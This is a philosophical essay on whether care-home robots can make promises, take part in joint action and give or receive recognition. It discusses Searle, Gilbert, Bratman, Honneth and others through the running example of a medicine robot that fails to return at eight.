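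### A compromise with constraints

Under a 2024 proposal about moral status, supporters of "moral individualism", the properties approach, and relationalists would each keep a weaker version of their view. Individualists could still cite properties such as sentience as reasons for treating a robot in a certain way, but they would have to give up the claim that any property provides an agent-neutral reason, meaning a reason for everybody whatever their outlook. The proposal adapts from Christine Korsgaard the idea that whether a property matters to someone depends on the values and roles through which they understand themselves. Relationalists would have to admit that properties are sometimes the right thing to cite, but they could keep their methods for examining how language, history and habit have shaped the boundaries of the moral community.

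The two views then become ways of deliberating, each suited to different occasions. People with very different outlooks who have to agree on how to treat robots, as in a hospital or an army, need a simple basis for agreement. They should ask which properties matter to those affected and write rules around them, much as ethics boards for animal research rely on sentience. The relational methods work better when people want to question their own outlook, with help from art and films such as *Her* and *Ex Machina*. The proposal's example is surgeons who wonder whether they could ever regard a machine they work with as a fellow surgeon.

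This is sensible advice for the care home. The managers could write a rule about who may switch off the medicine robot and base it on something everyone can check, while the residents argue over whether to call the robot "she". If those discussions changed what the residents cared about, the managers could revise the rule.

However, the compromise avoids the disagreement by changing the question. The strict relational and intentional accounts disagree about what makes something a participant. Choosing a method doesn't settle whether the rule version, which decided nothing when it kept its gripper shut, was taking part that night. The constraint on individualism is also hard to accept. Abolitionists thought that a slave's suffering was a reason for the slave owner too, whatever his view of himself. This is less of a problem for weak social subjecthood than for moral status, because it need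 not be shocking that a robot is a participant in one corridor and equipment in the next.

Even as a method, the compromise requires answering part of the original question first. Before writing rules, the managers have to identify the stakeholders and ask what matters to them. The residents and nurses are obviously stakeholders, but the managers would still have to decide whether the robot is one.

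## Promises, joint action and roles

Some social statuses exist as soon as the right people accept them, while others also require the bearer to do something. The managers of the care home can make the medicine robot the corridor's mascot by saying so, but they can't make it reliable that way, because a reliable robot has to arrive on time. The strict relational account is most convincing for statuses like mascot, and the intentional account is most convincing for roles whose holder has to keep appointments.

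### A banknote and a judge

John Searle developed the best-known theory of conferred statuses. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he imagines a high wall that keeps outsiders off a tribe's land. The wall crumbles to a line of stones, but the line still keeps outsiders out because everyone accepts it as a boundary. Searle calls a function that depends on such acceptance a *status function* and gives it the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a printed piece of paper (X) counts as a ten-pound note (Y) in Britain (C). Such a status brings rights, duties and permissions, which he calls deontic powers.

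Such a status usually comes from a general rule, so a thing can have it even if nobody ever treats it that way. Searle points out that a banknote that falls through a crack in the floor of the printing works is still money, while a forgery is not, even if many shopkeepers accept it. The home could rule that every robot of this model counts as a member of staff, including the one still in its box in the basement. This would help relationalists who want to protect robots by type, but the status would then depend on the rule and no longer on how residents greet the robot.

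A banknote gets its status from people's acceptance and doesn't need to understand anything to have it. A judge's status also comes from other people's acceptance, but her office consists mostly of powers, and someone has to use them. A banknote could not hear cases even if people accepted it as a judge. When Henry VI became king of England before his first birthday, acceptance gave him the office but not the ability to govern, so a council governed for him.

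A device can change people's duties without exercising any power. A red traffic light makes no decisions, but drivers must stop at it because the authorities have ruled that a red light counts as an order. Similarly, the home could rule that a shut gripper counts as a refusal to dispense, which a nurse may override only with a doctor's signature. Even the rule version of the robot, in which one line of code keeps the gripper shut, would then change what the nurse may do, although the home would be refusing, not the robot.

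The residents can make the medicine robot a mascot simply by accepting it as one, giving it a name and a place in the Christmas photograph. To make it a colleague, the managers can put it on the rota and give it a locker, but the nurses will also expect a colleague to notice when one of them is struggling and to object to a bad plan. Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, quote Dennett's remark that Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, would stop being merely a tool and become a colleague once it could fully take part in giving and evaluating reasons.

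A prescriber needs a licence, which others can give her, and must also judge whether a drug suits a patient. Regulators could let a robot issue repeat prescriptions under a fixed protocol, and its printout would then count as a prescription, just as a red light counts as an order to stop. The people who wrote the protocol would have made the judgement, and someone would still have to judge any case they had not foreseen.

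A community can give someone the standing to make promises, but that person still has to make them. The managers can't make the robot a promise-giver by declaring it one, though they can decide that its words count as a promise by the home.

### What acting together requires

Philosophers use the term *joint action* for what people do when they coordinate to pursue a shared goal. Two strangers who happen to walk down a street side by side are not walking together in this sense. Philosophers disagree about what makes a goal shared.

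Margaret Gilbert thinks joint action consists in a joint commitment, which the parties create together and none of them can cancel alone. Löhr (2022), in *Robot rights in joint action*, adapts her example of two people walking together. If Arnold goes so fast that Anita can hardly keep up, she is entitled to ask him to slow down. If he leaves a hike without telling her, she is entitled to an explanation when they next meet. On Gilbert's view, such entitlements are part of what it is to walk together.

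Michael Bratman, whose theory treats intentions as parts of plans, explains joint action in terms of individual intentions. Each person intends that they do the thing together, each intends to do it through plans that fit with the other's, and these intentions are common knowledge between them. Two people can't paint a house together if one insists on red and the other insists on blue. Bratman thinks that obligations usually accompany joint action but are not part of what makes it joint. Strasser and Wilby illustrate his requirement of a shared end with a cook who helps make hollandaise sauce at gunpoint, and so does his part without really collaborating.

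Gilbert's requirement is harder for a robot to meet, because the robot would have to bind itself to someone. Bratman's looks more achievable, since engineers can build a state that settles what the robot will do and shapes its later planning. But the robot would also have to represent what the resident intends and adjust when she changes her mind. Salice and Michael (2017), in *Joint commitments and group identification in human-robot interaction*, add that a joint commitment involves a group, so people would also have to identify with a group that includes a robot.

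Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues (2019), in *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction*, define commitment to cover both simple promises and joint projects. A person is committed when she has assured someone else that she will act in a certain way, the other person expects her to do so as a result, and both know this. If she fails to act, the other person has grounds to complain against her.

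### The robot that did not come back at eight

Suppose a resident with a bad hip asks for her painkiller at seven in the evening. The medicine robot tells her it is too early and that it will return at eight. She doesn't ring for the nurse, because she is waiting for the robot. At half past nine, the robot is still in its charging dock.

In the rule version, the sentence was a recording with a time filled in from a schedule, like an entry on a railway departure board. A passenger whose eight o'clock train leaves at half past nine may be furious with the railway, but the board has not broken a promise. The robot likewise malfunctioned, and this looked like a broken promise only because its announcement used the word "I".

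The resident can still have a complaint against the home, which installed the machine to tell people when help will come and wants them to rely on it. In the English case *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of an automatic car park makes an offer to drivers by presenting the ticket machine as ready to take their money. The home can likewise make promises through the robot, but only if it has authorised the robot to make them. If the trained version, which runs on a large learned model, made up an offer to bring whisky at eight, the home could reasonably deny having promised that.

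The trained version might also have made a promise of its own. It could have done so without intending to come, since people who lie about their intentions still make promises. But a promisor has to take on an obligation, and a parrot that has learned to say "back at eight" does not. The best evidence is what the robot did during the hour. If it put the visit into its plan, turned down a request that clashed with it and looked for another way up when the lift jammed, its words guided its actions much as Bratman thinks an intention does. If nothing it did after seven depended on what it had said, it took on no obligation, even if it sounded sincere.

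A forgetful nurse may also do nothing about her promise for an hour. But when the resident reminds her, she realizes she has let someone down, apologizes and fetches the pill at once. Fernandez Castro and colleagues want robots to have a similar ability. Their example is Rackham, a robot that guided visitors around the Space City museum from 2002 to 2005. Rackham already represented its own commitment to a task and its beliefs about the visitor's commitment, but it used these representations mostly when setting up the task. Under their proposal, a guide that went too fast would recognize "Wait for me!" as a complaint, apologize and slow down. If the visitor stopped following, it would stop, look back, and go over to ask whether everything was all right. They had not implemented the scheme when they described it.

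An apology alone doesn't show much, since station loudspeakers also apologise for delays. The important part is the change in behaviour. If the trained version responded to the resident's complaint by putting her first and warning the next resident of the delay, it would be hard to argue that its promise had meant nothing. It would have broken a commitment to her in roughly the sense that a young child can. An adult's promise seems to involve more, because an adult who breaks it may have to compensate for the loss, and a robot owns nothing to compensate with. The home may also have broken a promise because of the same malfunction, and who deserves the blame is a separate question.

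### What robots and their partners owe each other

Raul Hakli would deny that the robot had broken even a childlike commitment. In an abstract for the Collective Intentionality Conference's *Norms and commitments in human-robot cooperative interactions* (2020), he argues that robots lack the kind of autonomy that matters for personhood or moral agency. Strictly speaking, he thinks, they therefore can't hold commitments, have obligations or take part in joint action, and it is not appropriate to trust them. But engineers can still program them to behave just as cooperative partners would. Hakli proposes a *social stance*, which extends Dennett's intentional stance and lets people treat robots as partners for instrumental purposes. Although the robot can't commit to anything, the resident can plan her evening around what it says because this usually works.

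A robot without intentions is a device that people may find it useful to address as a partner. On Hakli's view, giving it intentions would not be enough to make it a real partner. But he moves too quickly from the claim that robots are not fit to be held responsible to the claim that they can't make commitments. A six-year-old is not fit to be held responsible as an adult is, but if she promises her brother half a biscuit and eats all of it, he has a complaint against her. Hakli could say that children are different because they will grow into responsible adults. That explains why parents hold children to their promises, but her brother's complaint doesn't seem to be about the adult she will become.

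People can also feel committed to a robot. John Michael, another speaker at the conference, has studied how to strengthen this feeling. Feeling committed may make people more patient when the robot works badly, more alert when it works so smoothly that the task becomes boring, and more willing to put effort into teaching it. These benefits fit Hakli's social stance well, since the feeling can produce them even if people owe the robot nothing.

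Löhr thinks people can owe a robot something. He considers only the entitlements that partners in a joint action have against each other, not the right to vote or the right not to be sold. In his example, Anita and Arnold are building a house together. He first imagines that Anita is a philosophical zombie, which behaves exactly like a human being but has no conscious experience, and then that she is a robot that behaves the same way. In both cases, if Arnold arrives late, Anita's criticism can still correct him, and his apology can still signal that he will cooperate in future. Löhr assumes that whether words such as "entitled" apply depends mainly on their function in coordinating people. If so, they apply to the robot Anita whether or not she feels anything.

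His argument covers only robots that can assess whether a criticism is justified, respond to it, and refuse to cooperate. A hiker who abandons a simpler robot owes an explanation only to the company that lent it to him. Suppose the resident tells the medicine robot that she will be in her room at eight, then goes to watch television. By the same test, the robot has a complaint against her only if it can object and take her excuse into account. The trained version might be able to do this, but with the rule version, only the staff could complain about the wasted trip.

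Löhr also argues that a robot's duties to its partner don't reduce to those of its owner. If a robot named Anita oversalts the soup, she can give the reason that she measured wrongly. The company's engineer can only explain how her algorithm works, much as a neuroscientist might explain why a boy spilled his milk.

Löhr says only that his assumption about words is "not implausible", but it needs more defence than that, because a cash machine also sets conditions for cooperating. It may keep a customer's card after three wrong codes, which makes people more careful, yet nobody owes the machine the right code. Löhr can answer that a cash machine can't weigh an excuse. But it isn't clear that the household robot in one of his own examples can do so either. When a man keeps pushing the robot, it refuses to make him a sandwich until he apologises, and a program could do that with a list of faces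 and a counter. Löhr's view therefore doesn't require feelings, but it does require responsiveness to reasons, as a moderate intentional account does.

### Roles and ends

Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, gives robots a more limited part. He says a joint action consists of individual actions that serve a collective end. Two men who lift a piano onto a truck have such an end, because neither could do it alone and each depends on the other. Two soldiers who shoot at the same drone have the same aim but no collective end, since either could destroy it alone. Two robots that adjusted to each other's movements could also load the piano, but Miller calls this a *joint doing* because the robots serve a function that people programmed into them instead of pursuing an end. A person and a robot can work together in a similar way, and the result then achieves the person's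 end and fulfills the robot's function.

On this view, a robot without intentions can still occupy a simple *organisational* role, such as moving and storing furniture in a warehouse. An *institutional* role, such as that of a doctor or teacher, comes with rights and duties, many of them moral. The person in the role must also be able to justify her actions to an authority. A manager can give a nurse an order, which the nurse may dispute, but can only control a robot. Miller concludes that robots can perform tasks within an institution but can't really hold an office there.

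Miller's best argument is that the ends of institutions are often vague. A government at war has to keep working out what winning means as circumstances change. A care home's aim of looking after its residents is just as vague. If a resident refuses his sleeping pill because he wants to stay awake for his daughter's call, the nurse has to decide what looking after him means that evening. The rule version can only compare labels, as a proxy for whether the pill would be good for him. Miller thinks such proxies become unreliable when moral considerations compete.

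Miller limits his analysis to existing robots, which he describes as confined to specialised tasks governed by precise rules. That description is true of the rule-based version, but less obviously of a trained model that could adjust its round after hearing about the daughter's call. He would add that robots can't care about the resident, whereas even an indifferent nurse is capable of caring. But then the role requires an emotional capacity as well as intention, and a robot could have intentions without that capacity.

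Strasser and Wilby think some interactions with machines are neither tool use nor full partnership. Infants act jointly with their parents, although they lack the integrated system of beliefs that Donald Davidson thought any intentional action requires. Strasser and Wilby therefore propose a *minimal joint action*, in which the person and the machine must meet different conditions. A person who takes what they call the "AI-stance" treats the machine as fully rational about means within the domain it was designed for, but incapable of evaluating ends. The medicine robot may be excellent at finding the quickest route to the resident's door to arrive by eight, but it can't consider whether arriving by then matters.

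The robot's inability to choose its ends seems to Strasser and Wilby to conflict with Bratman's requirement that both partners intend the shared end. But people can intend an end that someone else chose. A night nurse intends to complete the medicine round even though she didn't decide that there should be one. If a goal assigned by staff guides the robot's planning in the same way, the robot may come closer to meeting Bratman's condition than Strasser and Wilby suppose.

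Their minimal agency requires less than human intention, but it still requires some autonomy and the ability to learn from experience and respond to social cues. On this view, a robot that only plays recordings is a tool. The rule-based version can steer round a trolley, but it is little better because it doesn't learn from what happens at the door.

### Degrees and kinds of social agency

Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, make the "weak" in weak social subjecthood more precise. They hold that agency varies in degree and kind, and they reject what they call the threshold model, on which something either meets a fixed set of conditions or is not an agent at all. A self-driving car may be very good at controlling its movement but poor at following local customs for making way for an ambulance. Pedestrians in Lisbon might expect it to drive partly onto the pavement,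 which would alarm pedestrians in San Francisco. The medicine robot, too, could be excellent at navigation, passable at greetings and bad at judging when not to knock.

Symons and Abumusab use Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of minimal agency, which includes bacteria. A gliding bird also meets it because it adjusts its flight, but a drifting cloud does not. They argue that a chatbot meets the definition within a conversation because it is a distinguishable party to the exchange and shapes its replies according to rules. It doesn't need intentions or consciousness. Its agency also doesn't depend on how users see it, so a mechanical bear doesn't become an agent because children love it.

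The rule version of the medicine robot probably has minimal social agency on this account, since it steers itself, greets people and follows a rule at the door. So a robot with no intentions can be a social agent to a low degree. But this makes the definition's requirement that an agent act in accordance with a norm very weak, because engineers build rules into almost every automatic device, including lifts that won't move until the doorway is clear.

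We also can't tell from a general score for the robot's agency whether the resident has any reason to complain to it at half past nine, since that depends only on how the robot responds to reasons. A scale of agency is more useful if it scores each ability separately, because a robot could be weak in most respects but still respond to reasons well enough for a complaint to make sense.

Symons and Abumusab also say that chatbots don't generally occupy places in social hierarchies, and that a chatbot's position as an assistant or servant is fictional. Searle's theory suggests that even a device can hold some real positions. If the nurses have to wait for the robot's check before they hand out pills, the robot has a real place in the order of work, as a traffic light does on the road, though it has no feelings or ambitions about its rank.

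### Sociomorphing

In *Sociomorphing, Not Anthropomorphizing*, Seibt, Vestergaard and Damholdt (2020) argue that people sometimes perceive social capacities that a robot actually has, although these are not human ones. They call this *sociomorphing*. Researchers usually say instead that people *anthropomorphize* robots by projecting imaginary human capacities onto them.

*Carving Up Participation* (Zebrowski and McGraw, 2022) quotes Seibt and colleagues' example that someone can undress in front of a dog without shame. The owner treats the dog as a social being but not as a human one. Zebrowski's dog steals things and shows them to whoever is nearby to get chased, and the angrier Zebrowski gets, the more the dog seems to enjoy it. Zebrowski and the dog both keep the game going, though with very different abilities. Seibt and colleagues call such interactions *asymmetric* and have sketched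 a framework for classifying the kinds of sociality that people experience in them.

Sociomorphing requires the robot to have some actual social capacity, because people can't perceive a capacity that isn't there, but it doesn't require human intentions. The rule version might detect a person, turn towards her and wait for an answer. A resident who lets it finish turning and then speaks in short sentences is responding to what it can do. If the residents treated a mannequin in a nurse's uniform as a partner, they would be projecting. Zebrowski and McGraw think that even with today's robots, the human supplies most of the meaning in an interaction.

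The example of an owner undressing in front of her dog doesn't show much, since people also undress in front of a wardrobe. It shows which capacities she doesn't attribute to the dog, but not which ones she does. People also adjust to the real capacities of things that aren't social, as when they learn to wait for a slow automatic door. Seibt and colleagues therefore need a way to tell which capacities are social, and defining them as the ones people respond to socially would be circular.

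In *Anthropomorphism as Social Affordance*, Maeda and Stark argue that people misperceive chatbots when they see them as agents capable of reciprocal communication. They analyse cases in which AI companion applications have led to severe harm, including suicide. But they are writing about language models, which imitate human traits so fluently that people are likely to project onto them, whereas Seibt and colleagues claim only that *some* interactions with robots involve no projection. Both could be right about the same resident. When she waits for the robot to finish turning, she perceives something it can do, but if she thinks it is sorry to have missed her at eight, she is probably projecting regret onto it.

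## Recognition between people and robots

When a resident tells a medicine robot that she waited for it until half past nine, she wants a better schedule, but she also wants the robot to acknowledge that she had a right to expect it. Philosophers call this acknowledgement recognition and distinguish it from identification. A passport gate identifies thousands of travellers a day without acknowledging any of them, and the robot's camera can likewise identify the resident by her face without acknowledging her.

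Modern theories of recognition start from Hegel, who took up an idea of Johann Gottlieb Fichte's. Fichte argued in the 1790s that people become conscious of their own freedom only when another free being calls on them to respond. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), Hegel held that a self can't establish by introspection that it is free, but needs another self to acknowledge it and must acknowledge that self in turn. He wrote that "action from one side only would be useless", in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Recognition*.

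In Hegel's story, two selves meet, and each wants acknowledgement without giving any. They fight, risking their lives to show that they value freedom more than survival. If one dies, the survivor has nobody left to acknowledge him. If one gives in and becomes a slave, the master gets acknowledgement only from someone he regards as a thing, so it is worthless to him. A king who forces his subjects to call him great has the same problem. If a manufacturer built a robot to praise a resident every evening, the resident would get even less from it than the king gets from his subjects, who at least have an opinion of their king, even if they keep it to themselves.

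### Love, respect and esteem

The German philosopher Axel Honneth developed Hegel's idea into a theory of what people need from one another. A person gains self-confidence from the love of family and friends, self-respect from being respected as someone with equal rights, and self-esteem from being esteemed for what she contributes. Ikäheimo's *Primary Recognition and Secondary Recognition* defines love, respect and esteem narrowly enough to test each on a robot.

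In Ikäheimo's sense, loving someone means caring about their happiness for their own sake. A resident may be fond of the medicine robot and worry when it goes away for repair, but he can care about its happiness only if it has any. If it has none, his fondness is like the attachment he might feel to his late wife's piano.

Ikäheimo mentions robots as an obvious example of beings without attitudes such as love, but he doesn't argue for this. Suppose engineers made the trained version of the robot rank the residents' happiness above every other outcome, and not as a means to anything else. If a desire is just a state that ranks outcomes, as List holds, the robot would want the residents to be happy for their own sake, unlike a nurse who works only for her wages. Most people would still hesitate to call this love, probably because the robot would not suffer if the residents were miserable. Ikäheimo's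 definition of love doesn't mention suffering, so either the definition is incomplete or a robot could one day satisfy it.

For Ikäheimo, respecting someone means treating her as a co-author of the rules of the relationship. If a resident asks the night nurse not to knock after nine, the nurse should either comply or explain why she can't. The trained version of the robot might also comply, but compliance alone doesn't show respect, since a device with a settings menu could do the same. To treat the resident as a co-author, the robot would have to help work out the rule, for example by pointing out that her heart pill can't wait until morning and suggesting an earlier visit. It would need the same ability to receive respect, because residents can't share authorship with something that never proposes or disputes a rule. The rule version therefore can't give or receive respect. Legal recognition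 is a separate matter, and a legislature could grant it to either version.

Esteem is easy to confuse with politeness. Ikäheimo tests for it by asking whether gratitude is appropriate. He imagines a doctor who saves many lives but cares only about money and fame. People have good reason to value her work, but they hardly owe her gratitude, because she didn't do it even partly for her patients' sake. By this test, a resident who thanks the rule version of the robot is only being polite.

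A robot may say "well done" when a resident finishes her hip exercises. In a conference abstract, Laitinen describes feedback from robots as a combination of objective feedback and simulated recognition, and says that robots can send "real recognitive messages" without being recognizers themselves. This is plausible if a physiotherapist recorded the praise for patients who finish the exercises, because the robot then conveys the physiotherapist's esteem, much as a medal conveys a committee's. If the robot was instead trained to compose its own praise, there may be nobody whose esteem it conveys.

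### Creating a status or responding to one

Suppose the residents vote to recognize the robot as a member of the corridor. On the attribution model of recognition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the generation model, their vote gives the robot a new standing. On the response model, the vote acknowledges features the robot already has, and the residents can be wrong about them.

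The attribution and response models differ in the same way as the relational and intentional accounts. Under the attribution model, both versions of the robot have the same standing, because the residents can vote for either. Under a response model based on responsiveness to reasons, the residents would be wrong about the rule version but might be right about the trained version.

Ikäheimo's version of the idea that recognition creates persons gives little help to the strict relational account. He argues that recognition comes before norms, reasons and values, because these exist only for beings who love, respect and esteem. A norm disappears, for example, once nobody acknowledges it. This seems to support attribution, but Ikäheimo holds that persons are beings who *have* the attitudes of recognition, and he denies that these attitudes merely project a status onto the world. On this view,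 residents cannot make a robot a person just by recognizing it. A robot that everybody loved but that loved and respected nobody would still not be a person.

Laitinen (2007), in *Sorting Out Aspects of Personhood*, tries to combine the two models. Like the critics who cite slavery, he rejects the idea that racists could take away their victims' moral status by refusing to recognize them. He therefore argues that someone's capacities, such as self-consciousness and responsiveness to reasons, determine how others ought to treat her. But she is fully a person only if others also recognize her, and they do so adequately only if they respond to those capacities. On this view, the racists' victims lack the recognition that full personhood requires, and the racists are to blame.

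Laitinen doesn't require a person to be biologically alive, so a robot could in principle be one. If his view is adapted to weak social subjecthood, the trained version would become a full participant when residents respond to its ability to take account of reasons. A robot that had this ability but never met anyone would be only partly qualified, and the rule version would lack the ability altogether. Laitinen also mentions another sense of recognition, in which people create and grant an official status, as when a state makes someone a citizen. The residents can recognize the rule version in this sense, as they do by making it their mascot.

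### Whether the robot's judgement counts

Hegel's story of the master and slave suggests an argument that recognition between people and robots can't be mutual. Recognition counts only if it comes from someone whose judgement counts. A robot without intentions can't judge anything, so a person who recognizes it gets no recognition back.

Ikäheimo's more exact definition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes, requires that one party take another as having some attribute and that the second take the first as a relevant judge. For example, a nurse takes a resident as able to decide his own bedtime, and he takes her as someone whose opinion of him matters. If the rule version replaces the nurse, the resident may still regard it as a relevant judge, especially if he is lonely, but the robot doesn't take him as anything. If it replaces the resident, the nurse can take it as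 a colleague, but it can't take her as a judge. By this definition, the rule version can neither give nor receive recognition.

Infants are a difficulty for the view that someone is recognized only if she regards the recognizer as a relevant judge. A newborn doesn't regard her father this way, but few people would deny that his love is recognition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition* notes that most theories include the relationship between parents and babies, although many theorists also say that a recognizer must be able to see the other as free and equal. It doesn't help that the baby will later become able to recognize others, because her father's love would then be recognition only because of what she will do later, and love for a baby who dies young would be left out.

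A better reply is that babies do more than they seem to. In the "still face" experiments that the psychologist Edward Tronick began in the 1970s, mothers played with their babies, then suddenly stopped responding and kept their faces blank. The babies smiled and reached out to get a response, then looked away and often became upset. The mother's response matters to a baby who does this, even though the baby has no view of her mother's rights. Perhaps recognition can begin there, before anyone can judge. The rule version fails even this weaker requirement, because it would greet a coat on a chair and move on whether or not it got a response.

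In 1976, Dennett listed six conditions of personhood, which include both being recognized and recognizing others. A person is rational, is something to which people ascribe mental states, is the object of a certain attitude or stance, can reciprocate that stance, can communicate in language, and is conscious in some special way, such as being self-conscious. The third condition is relational, and in a passage Laitinen quotes, Dennett says that treating something as a person is "somehow and to some extent constitutive of its being a person". Laitinen calls this a mixed view because Dennett requires both capacities and the attitudes of others.

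A teddy bear can meet the third condition to some extent if a child treats it as a person, but it can't meet the fourth because it can't treat her as one. A newborn can't yet meet the fourth either, so Dennett's full personhood requires much more than taking part in family life. The trained robot might come close. If it expects the resident to be in her room because she *believes* it is coming at eight, it is treating her as a being with beliefs.

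Dennett's kind of reciprocity is easier for a robot to achieve than Hegel's, because a robot could predict a resident's beliefs accurately without giving any weight to her complaints. Similarly, a con man is very good at working out what his victim believes and wants, but he doesn't acknowledge that the victim has any claim on him. The trained version would come closer to Hegel's requirement if it changed its plans because the resident had given it a good reason.

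### Recognition in one direction

One could also drop the requirement that recognition be mutual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the usual, narrow sense of recognition with a wider one, which Laitinen calls "adequate regard". In the wider sense, people recognize anything whose valuable features they properly affirm, including an animal or a landscape, whether or not it is aware of being recognized.

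Juchniewicz (2024), in *Towards (Unilateral) Recognition of "the Technological Other"*, discusses American soldiers in Iraq who became attached to bomb-disposal robots. They named some, held funerals for others, and sometimes risked their lives to save them. The philosopher Nolen Gertz explains this as solidarity with machines that did a soldier's job. Juchniewicz objects that a cash machine does a bank clerk's job, but hardly anyone would risk their life for one. She thinks the soldiers responded to the robots' vulnerability, since the robots could be destroyed, and to their resistance, since destroying them took violence.

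But resistance matters to Honneth because a man who fights back against an attacker shows that he expected better treatment, which makes his resistance "morally decisive". A steel robot resists an explosion only physically, as a safe resists a burglar. Adequate regard must also respond to features that matter normatively, and durability is not obviously one of them. The soldiers' attachment was real and may have been a form of recognition, but to show that it was *adequate*, Juchniewicz would have to say what about the robots deserved it. Otherwise her account faces the objection that a status without intention is empty.

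### Mutual recognition through attention

In *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, Brinck and Balkenius (2018) still require recognition to be mutual, but they require much less of each side. They call their account deflationary because it replaces judgements about autonomy and rights with attention and coordinated movement. People use attention and movement to acknowledge each other long before they can state a reason, so Brinck and Balkenius think robots should have these abilities too.

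On Brinck and Balkenius's account, the exchange at a resident's door would begin with identification. The robot detects how she is moving and where she is looking, and may use what it knows from earlier evenings. It then confirms that it has noticed her, perhaps by slowing down or saying hello, and checks whether she has noticed it. Each lets the other influence what happens next, so she puts down her book and the robot waits. They then take turns, with the robot holding out the cup as she raises her hand and letting go when she has a firm grip. Brinck and Balkenius say two agents this closely coordinated have become one system.

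The rule-based version's greeting falls short because it is only part of a script. Brinck and Balkenius mention robots that keep taking turns without detecting that the person has not responded. They say a greeting serves a joint purpose only if the robot uses it to try to establish mutual recognition. They knew of no robot that fully met their requirements, but thought the necessary behaviour was within reach of existing machines.

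The resident and the robot would be equals only in a functional sense, as suitable partners for handing over medicine. Brinck and Balkenius expect even this limited equality to have practical benefits, because people who see a robot as a partner will adjust their movements to help it, whereas people who see it as a tool will merely watch it. They cite an experiment in which people became more helpful towards a robot that tried to match their mood. In *Communication Models in Human–Robot Interaction*, Frijns, Schürer and Koeszegi (2021) warn against symmetric models of human-robot communication and propose an asymmetric one. The two proposals are compatible as long as functional equality doesn't require both partners to have the same abilities.

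On the deflationary account, a robot recognizes a resident only if it attends to her while she attends to it, and adjusts to whether she has noticed. An electric bicycle also adjusts continually to its rider, but it doesn't recognize anyone because this mutual attention is missing. Residents can't give a mascot this ability by accepting it, so the account requires more than the strict relational one. It requires less than the intentional account because the robot doesn't need reasons for what it does.

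Brinck and Balkenius also say that reciprocity can't be fully described in non-normative terms. Researchers can measure the timing of turns, but this leaves out whatever makes each partner prepare for what the other will do next. If so, an engineer who reproduces the timing perfectly may still not produce recognition, which makes it harder to see why recognition should be achievable.

Even if the engineer succeeded, the robot could recognize the resident only as a partner in handing over a cup. When she complains that the robot didn't come at eight, it would need to treat what she says as a reason, which takes more than good timing and eye contact.

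### The robot as a mirror

Brinck and Balkenius favor attention over emotion partly for moral reasons. They argue that robots designed to win people's affection misrecognize their users in ways that correspond to Honneth's three forms of recognition. Such a robot offers an emotional relationship it can't have, denies the user equal standing by manipulating her feelings, and puts her in an undignified position. They blame the designers for this, not the robots.

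Bisconti and Carnevale, in *Alienation and Recognition*, argue that no recognition between people and robots is possible. They start from Alexandre Kojève's reading of Hegel, in which people want others to want them. A robot has no such desire and can't ask for recognition, so it is a "you" without an "I". Two people also negotiate what their relationship is. A care-home resident may think of the night nurse as a daughter, but the nurse can tell him that she is not. They argue that a robot can't challenge the meaning he gives their relationship, so it becomes a "relational mirror" that reflects his own ideas about the relationship as if they came from someone else.

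They call this alienation. They use the word as Honneth and Rahel Jaeggi do, for a disturbed relation to oneself and the world in which a person is less free to direct her own life, rather than in its older sense of losing one's true nature. They see the danger in the gap between the social abilities a robot was designed to simulate and the meaning a user gives to the interaction. The risk arises when the robot is convincing enough for her to form a bond but she imagines much more than is there. If the robot is too clumsy, she doesn't bond with it, and if she sees its abilities as they are, she can use it without harm.

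Bisconti and Carnevale also worry that users will get used to a partner who is always available and wants nothing, and will then expect the same from other people. They think children and elderly people are particularly at risk. The worry is reasonable, but they offer no measurements of how people who live with robots treat their families or nurses.

The medicine robot is also a poor mirror of the resident on the night it refuses him the pills he expected. Bisconti and Carnevale can answer that the refusal frustrated him only as a locked door would, without disputing what he and the robot are to each other. That is true of the version that follows a rule. But if he calls the trained version an old friend, it might reply that it is a machine and suggest ringing his brother, or it might agree because engineers trained it to please. Only the robot that agrees clearly mirrors his idea of the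 relationship. The other at least challenges that idea, even if it doesn't want anything from him.

Bisconti and Carnevale recommend making robots as sociable as possible while keeping users' ideas about them in line with what the robots can do. This fits Brinck and Balkenius's advice not to depend on emotional attachment. But the deflationary design could also lead users to overestimate a robot, because one that waits for a resident's glance and matches her pace gives her better grounds than a recorded greeting does for thinking that somebody is there.

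### The standing of people

Some philosophers also apply the relational view to human moral status, so robots may affect the status of people too. *Dangerous liaisons* argues that social AI creates problems for both this view and theories based on human traits. People often make mistakes in how they relate morally to others, and designers make this more likely by giving social AI traits and forms of interaction that prompt moral responses. If people can't trust these responses, they need another basis for deciding which relations confer status.

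Suppose a woman who lives on the corridor has advanced dementia. She seldom answers when people speak to her, and when she does, she repeats herself. The robot remembers everyone's birthday. After a year, her neighbours stop to talk to the robot and walk past her. They wrong her by ignoring her, just as the villagers wrong the man they shun, so her moral status does not depend only on these daily dealings. If it did, she would have lost some of it and the robot would have gained some.

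A relationalist can reply that we should expect such changes. According to *Towards a social-relational approach*, humans and robots are both relational entities, whose identity depends on their relations with others, and people who live with intelligent robots do not remain the same people. On this view, human standing has always depended on social life, so people have to maintain the practices that support it. This explains why the neighbours' behaviour matters, but not why they should maintain their relationship with her as well as the one with the robot.

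The relationalist could look for a basis for status within relationships. Liu and Wang's criterion of relational continuity would discount a resident's first charming evening with a robot, but this robot has been there for a year. Requiring that each party be able to hold the other to account would exclude the rule version, but it would also exclude the woman and make status depend on a capacity again.

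The best relational reply is again to appeal to a community's general practice. People accept every newborn and go on caring for those who can no longer respond, so the woman keeps her place in the community even if nobody on the corridor greets her. Barrow (2022) objects in *Thinking unwise* that Gunkel's approach judges each case separately and so gives too little guidance on how to act. Appealing to a general practice helps answer this objection because it gives the night staff a rule to follow, but it departs from Gunkel's view that a single encounter decides the matter. The reply also has an advantage over theories based on capacities. Laitinen lists the equality of all human beings as a challenge to his own view, which has difficulty explaining why someone who has lost many of her capacities is still an equal.

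But communities can have bad practices. If the whole town came to prefer robots to people with dementia, the relationalist could no longer appeal to the town's practice. A critic of the relational account could still point out that the woman can be frightened, lonely or in pain.

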